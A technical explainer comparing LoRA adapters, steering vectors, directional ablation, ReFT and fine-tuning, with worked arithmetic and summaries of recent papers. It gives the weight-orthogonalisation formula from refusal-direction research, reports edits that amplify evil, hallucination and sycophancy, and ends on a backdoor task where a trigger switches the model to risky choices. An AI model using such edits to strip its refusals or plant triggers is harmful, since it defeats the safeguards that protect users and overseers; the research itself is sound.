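A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 4096 entries in A and 4096 × 8 in B, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the number in the full matrix. A steering vector for the same layer has 4,096 entries.

The last column of the table gives file sizes for a model with 32 layers, with two such matrices adapted in each layer and two bytes per number. The file size for steering is based on one vector in every layer.

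| Change | Numbers per matrix or vector | Share of W | File for 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full change to W | 16,777,216 | 100% | 2.1 GB |
| Rank-8 adapter | 65,536 | 0.39% | 8.4 MB |
| Rank-1 adapter | 8,192 | 0.05% | 1.0 MB |
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 0.02% | 262 KB |

Many steering methods use a single layer, and one vector takes up 8 KB. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB.

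Adapters can be larger than this. Many programmers now adapt all seven large matrices in each layer, four for attention and three for the MLP. On Llama-3.1-8B, such an adapter has about 3 million parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, according to Thinking Machines. At two bytes per parameter, the larger one is a 1.4 GB file.

### Merging

A merged adapter gives the same output as an unmerged one, apart from rounding differences, which can matter during training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated practice answers with merged weights but kept the adapter separate when computing updates, so they had to correct for small numerical differences between the two.

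Merging loses the adapter's small file size, because the merged matrix has as many entries as W. Hu and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder to process requests for different adapters together, because each adapter needs its own merged weights. Subtracting an adapter in 16-bit arithmetic may not restore every weight exactly, so it is safer to keep a copy of W.

### Rank 1: a gate and a fixed direction

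At rank 1, A is a single row, a, and B is a single column, b. If b absorbs the scaling factor, the equation becomes

h' = Wh + (a·h)b

The adapter always adds the same direction, b, scaled by the dot product a·h. This dot product replaces the steering strength m, and the layer calculates it separately for every token.

In the first section's two-number example, the ΔW that added the first number to the second was a rank-1 adapter with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). For the input (3, 1), the gate a·h is 3 and the adapter adds (0, 3). For (0, 1), the gate is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. For (−2, 1), the gate is −2 and the adapter adds (0, −2). A steering vector adds the same values to every input, so one that leaves (0, 1) unchanged must be zero and can't change the other two inputs.

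The value of a·h is proportional to the component of h along a, and it is zero only when the two are at right angles. It has no threshold, so "gate" is a loose description. If a·h is nearly the same for every token, the adapter behaves much like a steering vector.

An adapter of higher rank is a sum of such gates, each with its own directions:

BAh = (a₁·h)b₁ + (a₂·h)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·h)bᵣ

One gate could respond to questions about medicine and add a direction that makes the answer more cautious, while another responds to computer code and changes the formatting. This dependence on the input also matters in attention. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, as the previous section explained, but an adapter on the key matrix adds a different vector to each token's key, so it can change which tokens a later token attends to.

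Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, recorded these gates in a working model. They trained rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which gave 448 gates. The training data was 1,000 problems with reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek R1. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model, but achieved 73 to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests.

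One gate responded consistently to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another responded to single letters used as mathematical variables. Ward and colleagues had a language model judge each gate from the passages that activated it most. The model rated 22% of the gates as having one clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary MLP neurons. Most of the improvement came from the MLP adapters. Without them, the adapted model did worse than the base model on one of the three tests.

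Ward and colleagues also tried steering with the adapter's directions, with inconclusive results. The vectors had little noticeable effect until they were more than 50 times their normal size, and then the model backtracked excessively. Perhaps the adapter works through many gates that act at particular tokens, and adding a constant vector along a few directions cannot reproduce this, but the experiment does not establish that explanation.

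### How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues originally reported that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better on four families of models, including GPT-3. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on harder tasks in programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompts with answers in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of plain text in another. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but did less damage to the model's other abilities.

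Thinking Machines studied when the gap disappears. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each condition, because a poor learning rate can make either method look worse than it is. On instruction-following and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning lowered the loss at nearly the same rate. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and did so sooner at lower ranks. A plausible explanation is that a small adapter runs out of capacity to store what the data contains.

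Results also depend on which matrices are adapted. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. In Thinking Machines' tests, attention-only adapters learned clearly less than MLP-only adapters, even when both had about 250 million parameters, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further benefit. LoRA and full fine-tuning both did best with small batches, but large batches hurt LoRA more. Raising the rank did not help, so the cause is probably the product form BA and not a lack of capacity.

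Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. On maths problems where the only feedback was whether the final answer was correct, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information such training provides. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, one for each right-or-wrong result. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times as many. In supervised training, by contrast, every token of every example answer provides information.

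These results cover typical fine-tuning datasets and models of up to about 30 billion parameters. They don't show that LoRA could replace full training on trillions of tokens.

### New directions in the weights

Two models can do equally well on the task they were trained for and still differ elsewhere. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such differences with the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into pieces much like those of an adapter:

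W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. The pieces with the largest σ have the most influence on the output. Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed each weight matrix before and after training. After full fine-tuning, the ten pieces with the largest σ in each matrix almost always had close counterparts in the original matrix, but after LoRA some did not. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a direction u in the tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every original u is below a chosen threshold.

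In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256. A rank-2048 adapter trained on maths had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. At that rank, however, the adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has as many entries as the matrix, so it doesn't reduce the number of parameters to train.

Intruder dimensions seem to cause forgetting, the loss of abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training. In LLaMA2-7B with a rank-256 maths adapter, shrinking these dimensions to 30% of their size reduced test accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by 33.3%. When they instead shrank an original direction of similar strength, forgetting got worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and left the rest of the matrix alone.

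LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the comparisons, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. But with a high learning rate, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning in RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text. Adapters with α fixed at 8 did as well on the target task as those whose α rose with the rank, but they had more intruder dimensions and forgot more.

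Training on several tasks in sequence also removed LoRA's advantage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each merge added intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. The researchers suggest keeping a separate adapter for each task. These results are consistent with Thinking Machines' findings, which mostly concern how well a model learns the new task rather than what it forgets.

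### Adapters of a few bytes

LoRA cannot shrink below one row and one column per adapted matrix. Morris and colleagues got around this limit by fixing almost everything in advance. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest pieces of W's own singular value decomposition and trains only a few numbers that control how to recombine them:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W, and each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on (v here is not a steering vector). Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so a handful of numbers can adjust the whole model.

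Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on the GSM8K maths problems after reinforcement learning that trained only 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes. The gain was either about 15 points or about 4, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88% in another. Results on harder tests are more informative. After training on harder problems, the same model's average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%, so training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

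Supervised training on GSM8K worked much less well at this size, reaching only 83% with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues' explanation is similar to that of Thinking Machines: a model that imitates example answers must also learn their irrelevant details, whereas a reward indicates what matters.

An adapter with thirteen parameters cannot store much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and learns only a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in their original training. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters to match Qwen's performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. All of these tests were in mathematics, so an adapter this small might fail at a task that requires new facts.

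### Generating an adapter from a description

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, generate adapters without a separate training run for each task. They use a hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs weights for another network. *PRISP* (2026) writes the method as

{(A, B) for every adapted layer} = H(t)

Here t is a plain-language description of the task and H is the hypernetwork. A user might describe a set of multiple-choice science questions, and H would produce the matrices in a single pass. The language model's own weights stay frozen.

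Developers must still train H first, on many tasks. Charakorn and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, they trained H to reproduce a library of existing adapters, and the copies it generated performed about as well as the originals on the benchmarks. In the second, they trained H directly on examples of the tasks, so that its adapters helped the language model give the right answers. This version did better on unfamiliar tasks as the number of training tasks grew. H could still generate an unsuitable adapter if the description left out something important or if the task was unlike any in its training.

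*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) describes a hypernetwork that generated adapters before LoRA existed. These were the earlier kind of adapter, with one small module after the attention part of each layer. According to *vSFT* (2026), researchers have since generated LoRA adapters from documents, code repositories and descriptions of skills for AI agents. *vSFT* uses a supervisor's written feedback to update an agent's adapter repeatedly while the agent is in use. *MoEGen* (2026) generates new A and B matrices for each input, so the directions that the adapter reads and writes can change from one prompt to the next.

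## Where steering and fine-tuning are the same change, and where they differ

Some steering edits are exactly equivalent to a change in the weights and differ only in how the edit is stored. Others match a weight change approximately, and only while the change is small. Which case applies depends mainly on whether the edit varies with the input and which part of the model's computation it can use.

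### A fixed vector is a change of bias

A layer that computes Wh + b and then adds a steering term mv could simply use a different bias:

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

If the bias b is (1, 0) and the hook adds mv = (0, 3), a programmer can remove the hook, store (1, 3) as the new bias, and get the same output for every input. If the model has no bias, the new bias is mv.

Some researchers train steering vectors directly in this form. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only a bias vector in each layer matched the maths performance of models fully fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. *Label-free steering* (2026) describes training a bias on the last matrix of every MLP in Qwen2.5-7B without showing the model any correct answers. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose to 72%, a gain of 21 to 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval). But the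 training used the same 500 problems as the test, so the result doesn't show how much the model would improve on new ones.

Adding a steering vector is equivalent to adding a bias under two conditions. First, the vector must apply to every token, as a bias does. CAA adds its vector only after the user's prompt, and CAST adds one only when its condition holds, so a fixed bias cannot reproduce either. Second, nothing nonlinear can come between the bias and the residual stream. A bias on the MLP's first matrix does not meet this condition, nor does one on its last matrix in Gemma 2, which rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that the gradient for a steering vector is the gradient at the residual stream times the steering strength. The gradient for a bias inside the layer also depends on the slope of whatever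 function follows it, so the two may learn different things from the same training data.

A bias on the attention values is another case where steering and fine-tuning are exactly the same change. A vector added to every value comes out of the head unchanged, as explained earlier, and the output matrix turns it into another fixed vector. *BEFT* (2025) uses this to show that a bias on the values is equivalent to a bias on the attention output.

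### One formula for three kinds of edit

Xu and colleagues put weight changes and steering into a single formula:

h' = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The three kinds of edit differ in which terms they use. In the table, d_in and d_out are the lengths of the layer's input and output.

| Edit | New output | Added to the activation | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one matrix and its bias | (W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb) | m(ΔWh + Δb) | d_in × d_out + d_out |
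| LoRA | (W + mBA)h + b | mBAh | r(d_in + d_out) |
| Steering vector | Wh + (b + mΔb) | mΔb | d_out |

An operator can therefore vary an adapter's strength or reverse its sign, just as with a steering vector. Xu and colleagues did this for all three edits and found that behaviour and utility followed similar curves (described in a later section).

Steering and LoRA can produce similar curves without being interchangeable. A standard LoRA adapter's change is linear in its input, so if it adds (0, 2) for some input h, it must add (0, −2) for −h. It therefore cannot add the same nonzero vector to every input, as steering does. Neither method is a special case of the other, although each can approximate the other on the inputs a model receives.

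### When a rank-1 adapter acts like a steering vector

Suppose a rank-1 adapter has output direction b = (0, 2), and its gate a·h is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three tokens. The adapter adds (0, 1.8), (0, 2) and (0, 2.2). A steering vector of (0, 2) would differ from these by at most 0.2.

Now suppose the gate is 0, 0 and 3. The adapter adds nothing to the first two tokens and (0, 6) to the third. The average gate is still 1, so the best single steering vector is still (0, 2). But adding it changes the first two tokens as well, and changes the last one by only a third as much as the adapter does. Measured by squared length, the steering vector reproduces 99.3% of the adapter's effect in the first case and 33% in the second.

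A gate can be nearly constant when the activations entering a layer share a large component and the vector *a* points along it. This happens in practice. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that steering vectors extracted from trained adapters reproduced much of the adapters' effect.

Since a higher-rank adapter is a sum of such gates, *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA as a form of conditional steering.

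Even without an adapter, steering can also vary with the input, as in CAST or when a probe sets the strength. *GAPS* (2026) describes a finer-grained method that gates each entry of the activation separately. It steers an entry only if that entry distinguished the wanted concept from the unwanted one in the examples and its current value is more like those for the unwanted concept.

Varying the edit with the input doesn't always help. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares trained steering vectors with LoRA adapters that have the same number of parameters, in models that generate images and video. It found no detectable advantage for the adapters. The direction of the vectors mattered. On one image model, the trained vectors raised an image-quality score by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.7. The adapters had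 a rank of only 1 or 2, and the models were not language models, so the result may not apply to a typical LoRA adapter on a chatbot.

### Writing ablation into the weights

What directional ablation removes depends on the input, but editing the weights can reproduce the ablation exactly if it applies throughout the model.

Let u be any direction of length 1, and let x be the residual stream before some matrix W adds its output, Wt. If ablation has already removed everything along u from x, then ablating the new sum only has to remove what W has just added:

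x + Wt − u(u·Wt) = x + (W − uuᵀW)t

Replacing W with W' = W − uuᵀW therefore has the same effect as the hook. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives this proof and calls the edit weight orthogonalisation.

For example, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and let W multiply both numbers of its input by 5. For the input (1, 0), W outputs (5, 0), whose projection on u is 3. Ablation subtracts 3u and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The edited matrix has rows (3.2, −2.4) and (−2.4, 1.8), so it maps (1, 0) to the same result without a separate subtraction.

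The subtracted matrix uuᵀW has rank 1. Ablating a direction throughout a model is therefore the same as attaching a rank-1 adapter to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Each adapter's gate is the amount that the original matrix would have written along u. The adapters need no training, because u and W determine each one completely.

The edit works only if it changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists these as the embedding matrix, any positional embedding matrix, and the output matrices of attention and the MLPs. The edit must also change any biases that write to the stream in the same way.

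Hooks have to ablate a direction throughout the model, because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used hooks to remove one direction at all 80 layers of a model. The number of test answers showing the behaviour under study fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test items were swapped. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the behaviour intact.

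Ablation at a single layer has no equivalent weight edit, because the hook removes everything earlier layers have written along u, whereas editing one matrix removes only what that matrix writes.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy gives a "task vector". Adding it to the base model strengthens the trained behaviour, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, construct something similar from a steering vector, without any fine-tuning:

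ΔW = αsqᵀ, where q = Σᵢ sign(μ·vᵢ)σᵢvᵢ

Here s is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and μ is the layer's average input. The vᵢ are the input directions in W's singular value decomposition, with strengths σᵢ. The sign is +1 or −1, chosen so that the average input has a positive gate and moves in the direction of s. The overall size of qᵀ matches that of W, so α sets the size of the edit relative to the original matrix. Perin and colleagues used α values of 0.03 to 0.05.

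Suppose W has strengths 2 and 1 along the input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average input is (3, −1). Then q is (2, −1). With α = 0.04, the edit adds 0.04 × 7 = 0.28 times s to the result for the average input. For the input (0, 1), it adds −0.04s, a small change in the opposite direction. The edit is a rank-1 adapter whose gate is positive for the average input, but not necessarily for every input.

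Because the formula is linear in s, adding two edits is exactly the same as making one edit from the sum of their directions, but only if both edits use the same average input. Perin and colleagues estimated a separate average for each trait, so their combined edits follow this rule only approximately.

The tests covered three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. The edits changed the attention output matrices in 6 to 17 layers of two models. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each method, the table gives the highest trait score among settings that kept coherence at 70 or above.

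| Model and trait | Base | Steering | Training-free edit | Fine-tuned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: evil | 0 | 14 | 63 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: hallucination | 17 | 62 | 99 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: evil | 0 | 9 | 62 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: hallucination | 11 | 89 | 100 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

The training-free edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 1.1 points and scores on GSM8K by at most 4.4. Coherence fell more. For example, the hallucination edit lowered Llama's coherence from 91 to 74.

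Subtracting the edits also suppressed the traits. Under system prompts that instructed Llama to be evil, subtraction cut its evil score from 95 to 0.5, while reversed steering cut it only to 59. Subtracting all three edits from Qwen suppressed all three traits but lowered its GSM8K score from 79% to 70%.

The comparison in the table favours the weight edit because it changed many layers, while steering changed only one. For Llama's sycophancy, the best steering strength was the highest one tested, so a higher one might have done better. Perin and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test on Llama, applying both methods at layer 16 over the same range of strengths. The weight edit still gave a better trade-off between the trait and MMLU. They suggest the advantage comes from encoding the change in the weights.

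That explanation can't be quite right, because a hook could multiply s by αq·h for each token and produce exactly the same outputs without changing any weights. A more likely reason is that the gate makes this edit vary with the input, while the steering vector stays fixed.

Another way to move steering into the weights is to train an adapter to imitate it. *The Halt Vector* (2026) does this with a steering vector meant to make reasoning more efficient. The adapter covers layers 0 to 18 and is trained to make the whole activation at layer 18 match the one that steering would have produced. This worked with only 24 training problems. Matching only the projection along the steering direction failed because the adapter could distort the rest of the activation.

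### ReFT makes the edit depend on the activation

*ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, introduced a family of methods that train a function to edit activations while the model's weights stay frozen. The main version, LoReFT, builds on the earlier formula for setting an activation's projection to a chosen value, z. LoReFT calculates z from the activation itself. At rank 1, it computes

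h' = h + (z − h·u)u, where z = w·h + β

Training adjusts u, w and β. With u = (0.6, 0, 0.8), w = (1, 2, 0) and β = 1, the activation (2, 1, 1) has a projection of 2 onto u and a target z of 5. LoReFT adds 3u to make the projection 5, which gives (3.8, 1, 3.4). At higher ranks, it does this along several perpendicular directions.

A simpler version, DiReFT, leaves out the subtraction and adds (w·h + β)v, where v is also trained. This amounts to a rank-1 adapter plus a steering vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that ReFT often needs a rank of at least 4 to work well, which takes about eight times as many parameters as a steering vector.

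ReFT can also be equivalent to a weight change. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, work this out for an edit to the MLP's output. If W_d is the MLP's last matrix and m is its input, the rank-1 edit gives

(W_d + u(w − u)ᵀW_d)m + βu

This is a rank-1 change to W_d plus a change to the bias, so a programmer could merge it into the model. But that works only if the edit applies to every token, and ReFT's code by default edits only the last token of the prompt.

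### What steering before an MLP can miss

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask a more general question: when can an edit to activations reproduce what fine-tuning does to an MLP? Most recent models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices. Two of them process the same input, and the MLP multiplies their results entry by entry (written ⊙) before applying the third:

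m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

output = W_d m

Here φ is the nonlinear function. Suppose steering adds a small vector δ to the MLP's input. To first order, which means ignoring products of small changes, the output changes by

W_d[φ'(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g δ) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u δ)]

where φ' is the slope of φ. If fine-tuning instead makes small changes to all three matrices, the output changes by

ΔW_d m + W_d[φ'(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

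The expressions in brackets have the same form, and they are equal if W_g δ = ΔW_g h and W_u δ = ΔW_u h. Fine-tuning the last matrix also adds the term ΔW_d m, which has no counterpart when the MLP's input is steered.

A tiny MLP illustrates the difference. Its input is the single number h = 2, its weights W_g and W_u are both 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, so m = 2 × 2 = 4. If W_d is (1, 0), the output is (4, 0).

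- Adding 0.1 to h gives 2.1 × 2.1, so the output is (4.41, 0). Raising W_g and W_u by 5% gives exactly the same result.
- Changing W_d to (1, 0.1) gives (4, 0.4). No change to h can produce this, because the original W_d always writes 0 as the second number.

The same MLP also shows why the changes have to be small. The first-order formula predicts 4.4 for the first edit, close to the true value of 4.41. If steering adds 2 to h instead of 0.1, the formula predicts 12, but the true value is 16. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their result may break down for large changes, and many steering experiments use strong vectors.

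The missing term may matter less in a real model than in the example. W_d usually has several times as many columns as rows, so it can probably produce any vector in the residual stream. Some δ might then reproduce the effect of ΔW_d m on a given token. But that δ could be large, and it would have to be different for each token.

### Steering after the whole layer

Adding the edit to the MLP's output avoids this problem, since the right vector can produce any output. Its weakness, according to Adila and colleagues, is that the layer's result also includes the residual stream that bypasses the MLP and carries the output of attention. In a small Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% of the size of the layer's full result. They therefore recommend editing the stream after the MLP's output has joined it, which they call post-block steering.

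A fixed steering vector has the same effect whether it is added to the MLP's output or after the whole layer, as the first section noted. The position matters when the edit depends on the activations it reads. In the extreme case where the MLP's last matrix is all zeros, an edit that reads only the MLP's output always receives zeros, so it can only add a constant. An edit after the whole layer can still respond to the rest of the residual stream.

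Editing after the layer isn't always better, though, because there the MLP's output is already mixed with everything else. If the two parts occupy separate directions, a linear edit can pick out the MLP's part and reproduce any linear edit made before the mixing. If they overlap, Adila and colleagues show that the best achievable relative error is

Σᵢ pᵢ sin²θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the desired edit in its i-th component, and θᵢ is the angle between that component's pattern across the inputs and the patterns available after mixing. If 90% of the edit has an angle of 0° and 10% has an angle of 90°, the error is 10%.

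An operator also can't merge a post-block edit into the weights the way they can merge a LoRA adapter, because no single weight matrix in a standard transformer multiplies the whole residual stream.

### Functions that each method can and cannot express

Adila and colleagues use a small example to show that neither method can do everything the other can. Their model takes a number x and outputs the pair (x + F(x), 0), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. F(x) represents the MLP, and the x added to it represents the part that bypasses the MLP.

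Fine-tuning the MLP's last matrix can change how much of F(x) goes into each output, but it cannot move x:

(x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x))

Linear steering after the layer receives only the sum, so it must treat x and F(x) alike:

(β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x)))

The table applies these formulas to three targets.

| Target | At x = 1 | At x = −1 | Fine-tuning | Steering | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
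| Second output equals F(x) | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second output equals x + F(x) | 2 | −1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| First output is the absolute value of x | 1 | 1 | No | No | Yes |

The last target requires both fine-tuning, which changes the first output to x − 2F(x), and steering, which multiplies that output by −1.

These limits apply only when fine-tuning is restricted to the MLP's last matrix. If it could also change the first matrix, it could replace F(x) with F(−x) and produce the absolute value of x, which equals x + 2F(−x). A nonlinear steering function could get around the limits on steering. The example therefore shows what restricted versions of the two methods can do, and full fine-tuning is more flexible.

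### How close trained steering comes to fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues then trained a small post-block adapter at the end of every layer:

h' = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices like the A and B of LoRA. In the main experiments φ leaves its input unchanged, so the edit is linear. The paper compares this adapter with full fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT, with all three adapters at rank 8, on six tasks: BoolQ, Winogrande and ARC-Challenge, which test reading and common sense; GSM8K and AQuA, which test maths; and ListOps, which tests the evaluation of long nested expressions.

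The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. The last column is for a version that trained one fixed steering vector per layer.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block adapter | Fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

On the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA averaged 0.1 points above full fine-tuning, while the fixed vectors averaged 1.7 points below it. The post-block adapter beat full fine-tuning on BoolQ, Winogrande and ListOps but scored slightly lower on GSM8K.

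The post-block adapter did this with about a tenth as many parameters as LoRA (0.04% of the model against 0.45%, for the smallest models). But the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it consistently outperforms LoRA. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA scored higher on all six tasks. On Gemma 3 1B, LoRA's lower average comes entirely from ListOps, where it trailed full fine-tuning by 12.2 points and its scores varied widely between runs. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on three of the other five tasks.

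The steering method that came within a point of fine-tuning is a trained function, applied at every layer, whose output depends on the activation. In that respect it is much closer to LoRA than to a vector computed from contrasting prompts, so its result does not show that "steering" in the usual sense matches fine-tuning. The fixed vectors did noticeably worse, although they too were trained and covered every layer. Adila and colleagues also note that they changed both the position within the layer and the number of layers at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

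A steered model and a fine-tuned model can reach similar accuracy through different computations. Adila and Cooper subtracted a base model's activations from a fully fine-tuned model's, which gives the exact vector that steering would have to add at each token. They then looked for the linear function of the activation that best predicted these vectors. Steering with that function matched the fine-tuned model's output probabilities about as well as ReFT did, or worse. The trained post-block adapters may therefore have learned different solutions to the tasks than the fine-tuned model did.

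In a reinforcement-learning test on GSM8K, the post-block adapter did better than LoRA. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 10.2%. Training raised the score to 84.7% with the nonlinear version of the adapter, 84.3% with the linear version, and 81.5% with LoRA. These are averages over three runs, with a spread of less than a point. The starting score is so low that much of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer in the expected format and length. In an instruction-following test on Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates were 11.3% for the post-block adapter, 10.5% for LoRA, and 11.5% for full fine-tuning. The standard errors were about half a point, so these differences are too small to show which method is better.

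### Training both at once

If weight changes and steering can express different functions, training them together should help. At first it hardly did. Adila and colleagues found that the two sets of matrices learned nearly the same directions early in training, because both were correcting the same errors from similar inputs. They fixed this by removing from W₂ any part that overlapped with the output directions of the LoRA adapter:

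W₂ → (I − VVᵀ)W₂

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions LoRA writes to, and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

Adila and colleagues tested this combination on three models and three tasks. It had the best score in three of the nine cases, tied for best in two, and trailed another method in four. They report that it gains up to 3.8 points over either method alone. That figure matches its lead over a rank-8 LoRA adapter on BoolQ with Llama 3.2 1B, where the combination scored 88.5%. A rank-16 adapter, which has slightly more parameters than the combination, scored 88.4%. Across the nine cases, the combination never beat the best alternative by more than 0.6 points.

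## What trained adapters have learned, which is often close to one direction

A rank-64 adapter can write to its layer's output in 64 independent directions. When researchers record what such adapters add, they often find nearly the same direction at every token, so the adapter works much like a steering vector. The evidence for this is good for adapters trained on narrow datasets, where every example teaches the same thing, but weaker for adapters trained for reasoning.

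### Adapters that push the same way on unrelated text

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that test whether a model can draw conclusions that no single training example contains:

- **Risk:** the model learns always to pick the riskier of two options (or always the safer one), without labels marking which is which. The test asks whether it describes itself as a risk-taker.
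- **Locations:** the training data gives distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities. The test asks for the city's real name.
- **Functions:** the training data gives inputs and outputs of a Python function with a random codename. The test asks for a description of the function.

An adapter on one MLP matrix, in the best layer for each task, did at least as well as adapters on every layer. On the locations and functions tasks, the all-layer adapters failed the test almost completely, probably because they overfitted the training data.

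Wang and colleagues then recorded what the single-layer adapters added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They compared all 780 pairs of these vectors. The cosine similarities were almost always close to 1 or −1, so the adapter's output was roughly

BAh ≈ g(h)u

Here u is a fixed direction and g(h) is a number that depends on the token. For a steering vector, g(h) would also need to be constant, and cosine similarity can't show whether it is, because it doesn't depend on length. Wang and colleagues also took absolute values, which hides any change of sign.

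To address this gap, they next averaged the adapter's directions, scaled the result to the adapter's average strength, and added it as a fixed vector. On the function 3x + 2, these extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well overall. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the direction, and the variation in g(h) probably accounts for some of the rest.

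Vectors trained directly by gradient descent matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks. The hook helped somewhat by adding the vectors only at chosen tokens. For locations and functions, these were the tokens of the codename.

Some of the directions extracted from the adapters can be interpreted. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the direction for safe choices by the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens included "lowering", "cautious" and Chinese and Kannada words for "less", but also the unrelated "clarinet". The direction for Tokyo produced nothing recognisable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept and uses it in many other computations, and that training finds this representation and pushes activations towards it. This would explain why the model can answer questions unlike any in its training data.

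### A fixed vector that responds to a trigger

In a fourth task, the model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise, which is known as a backdoor. Always adding the same vector to the last token gave almost 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, even though the task seemed to require an edit that varies with the input.

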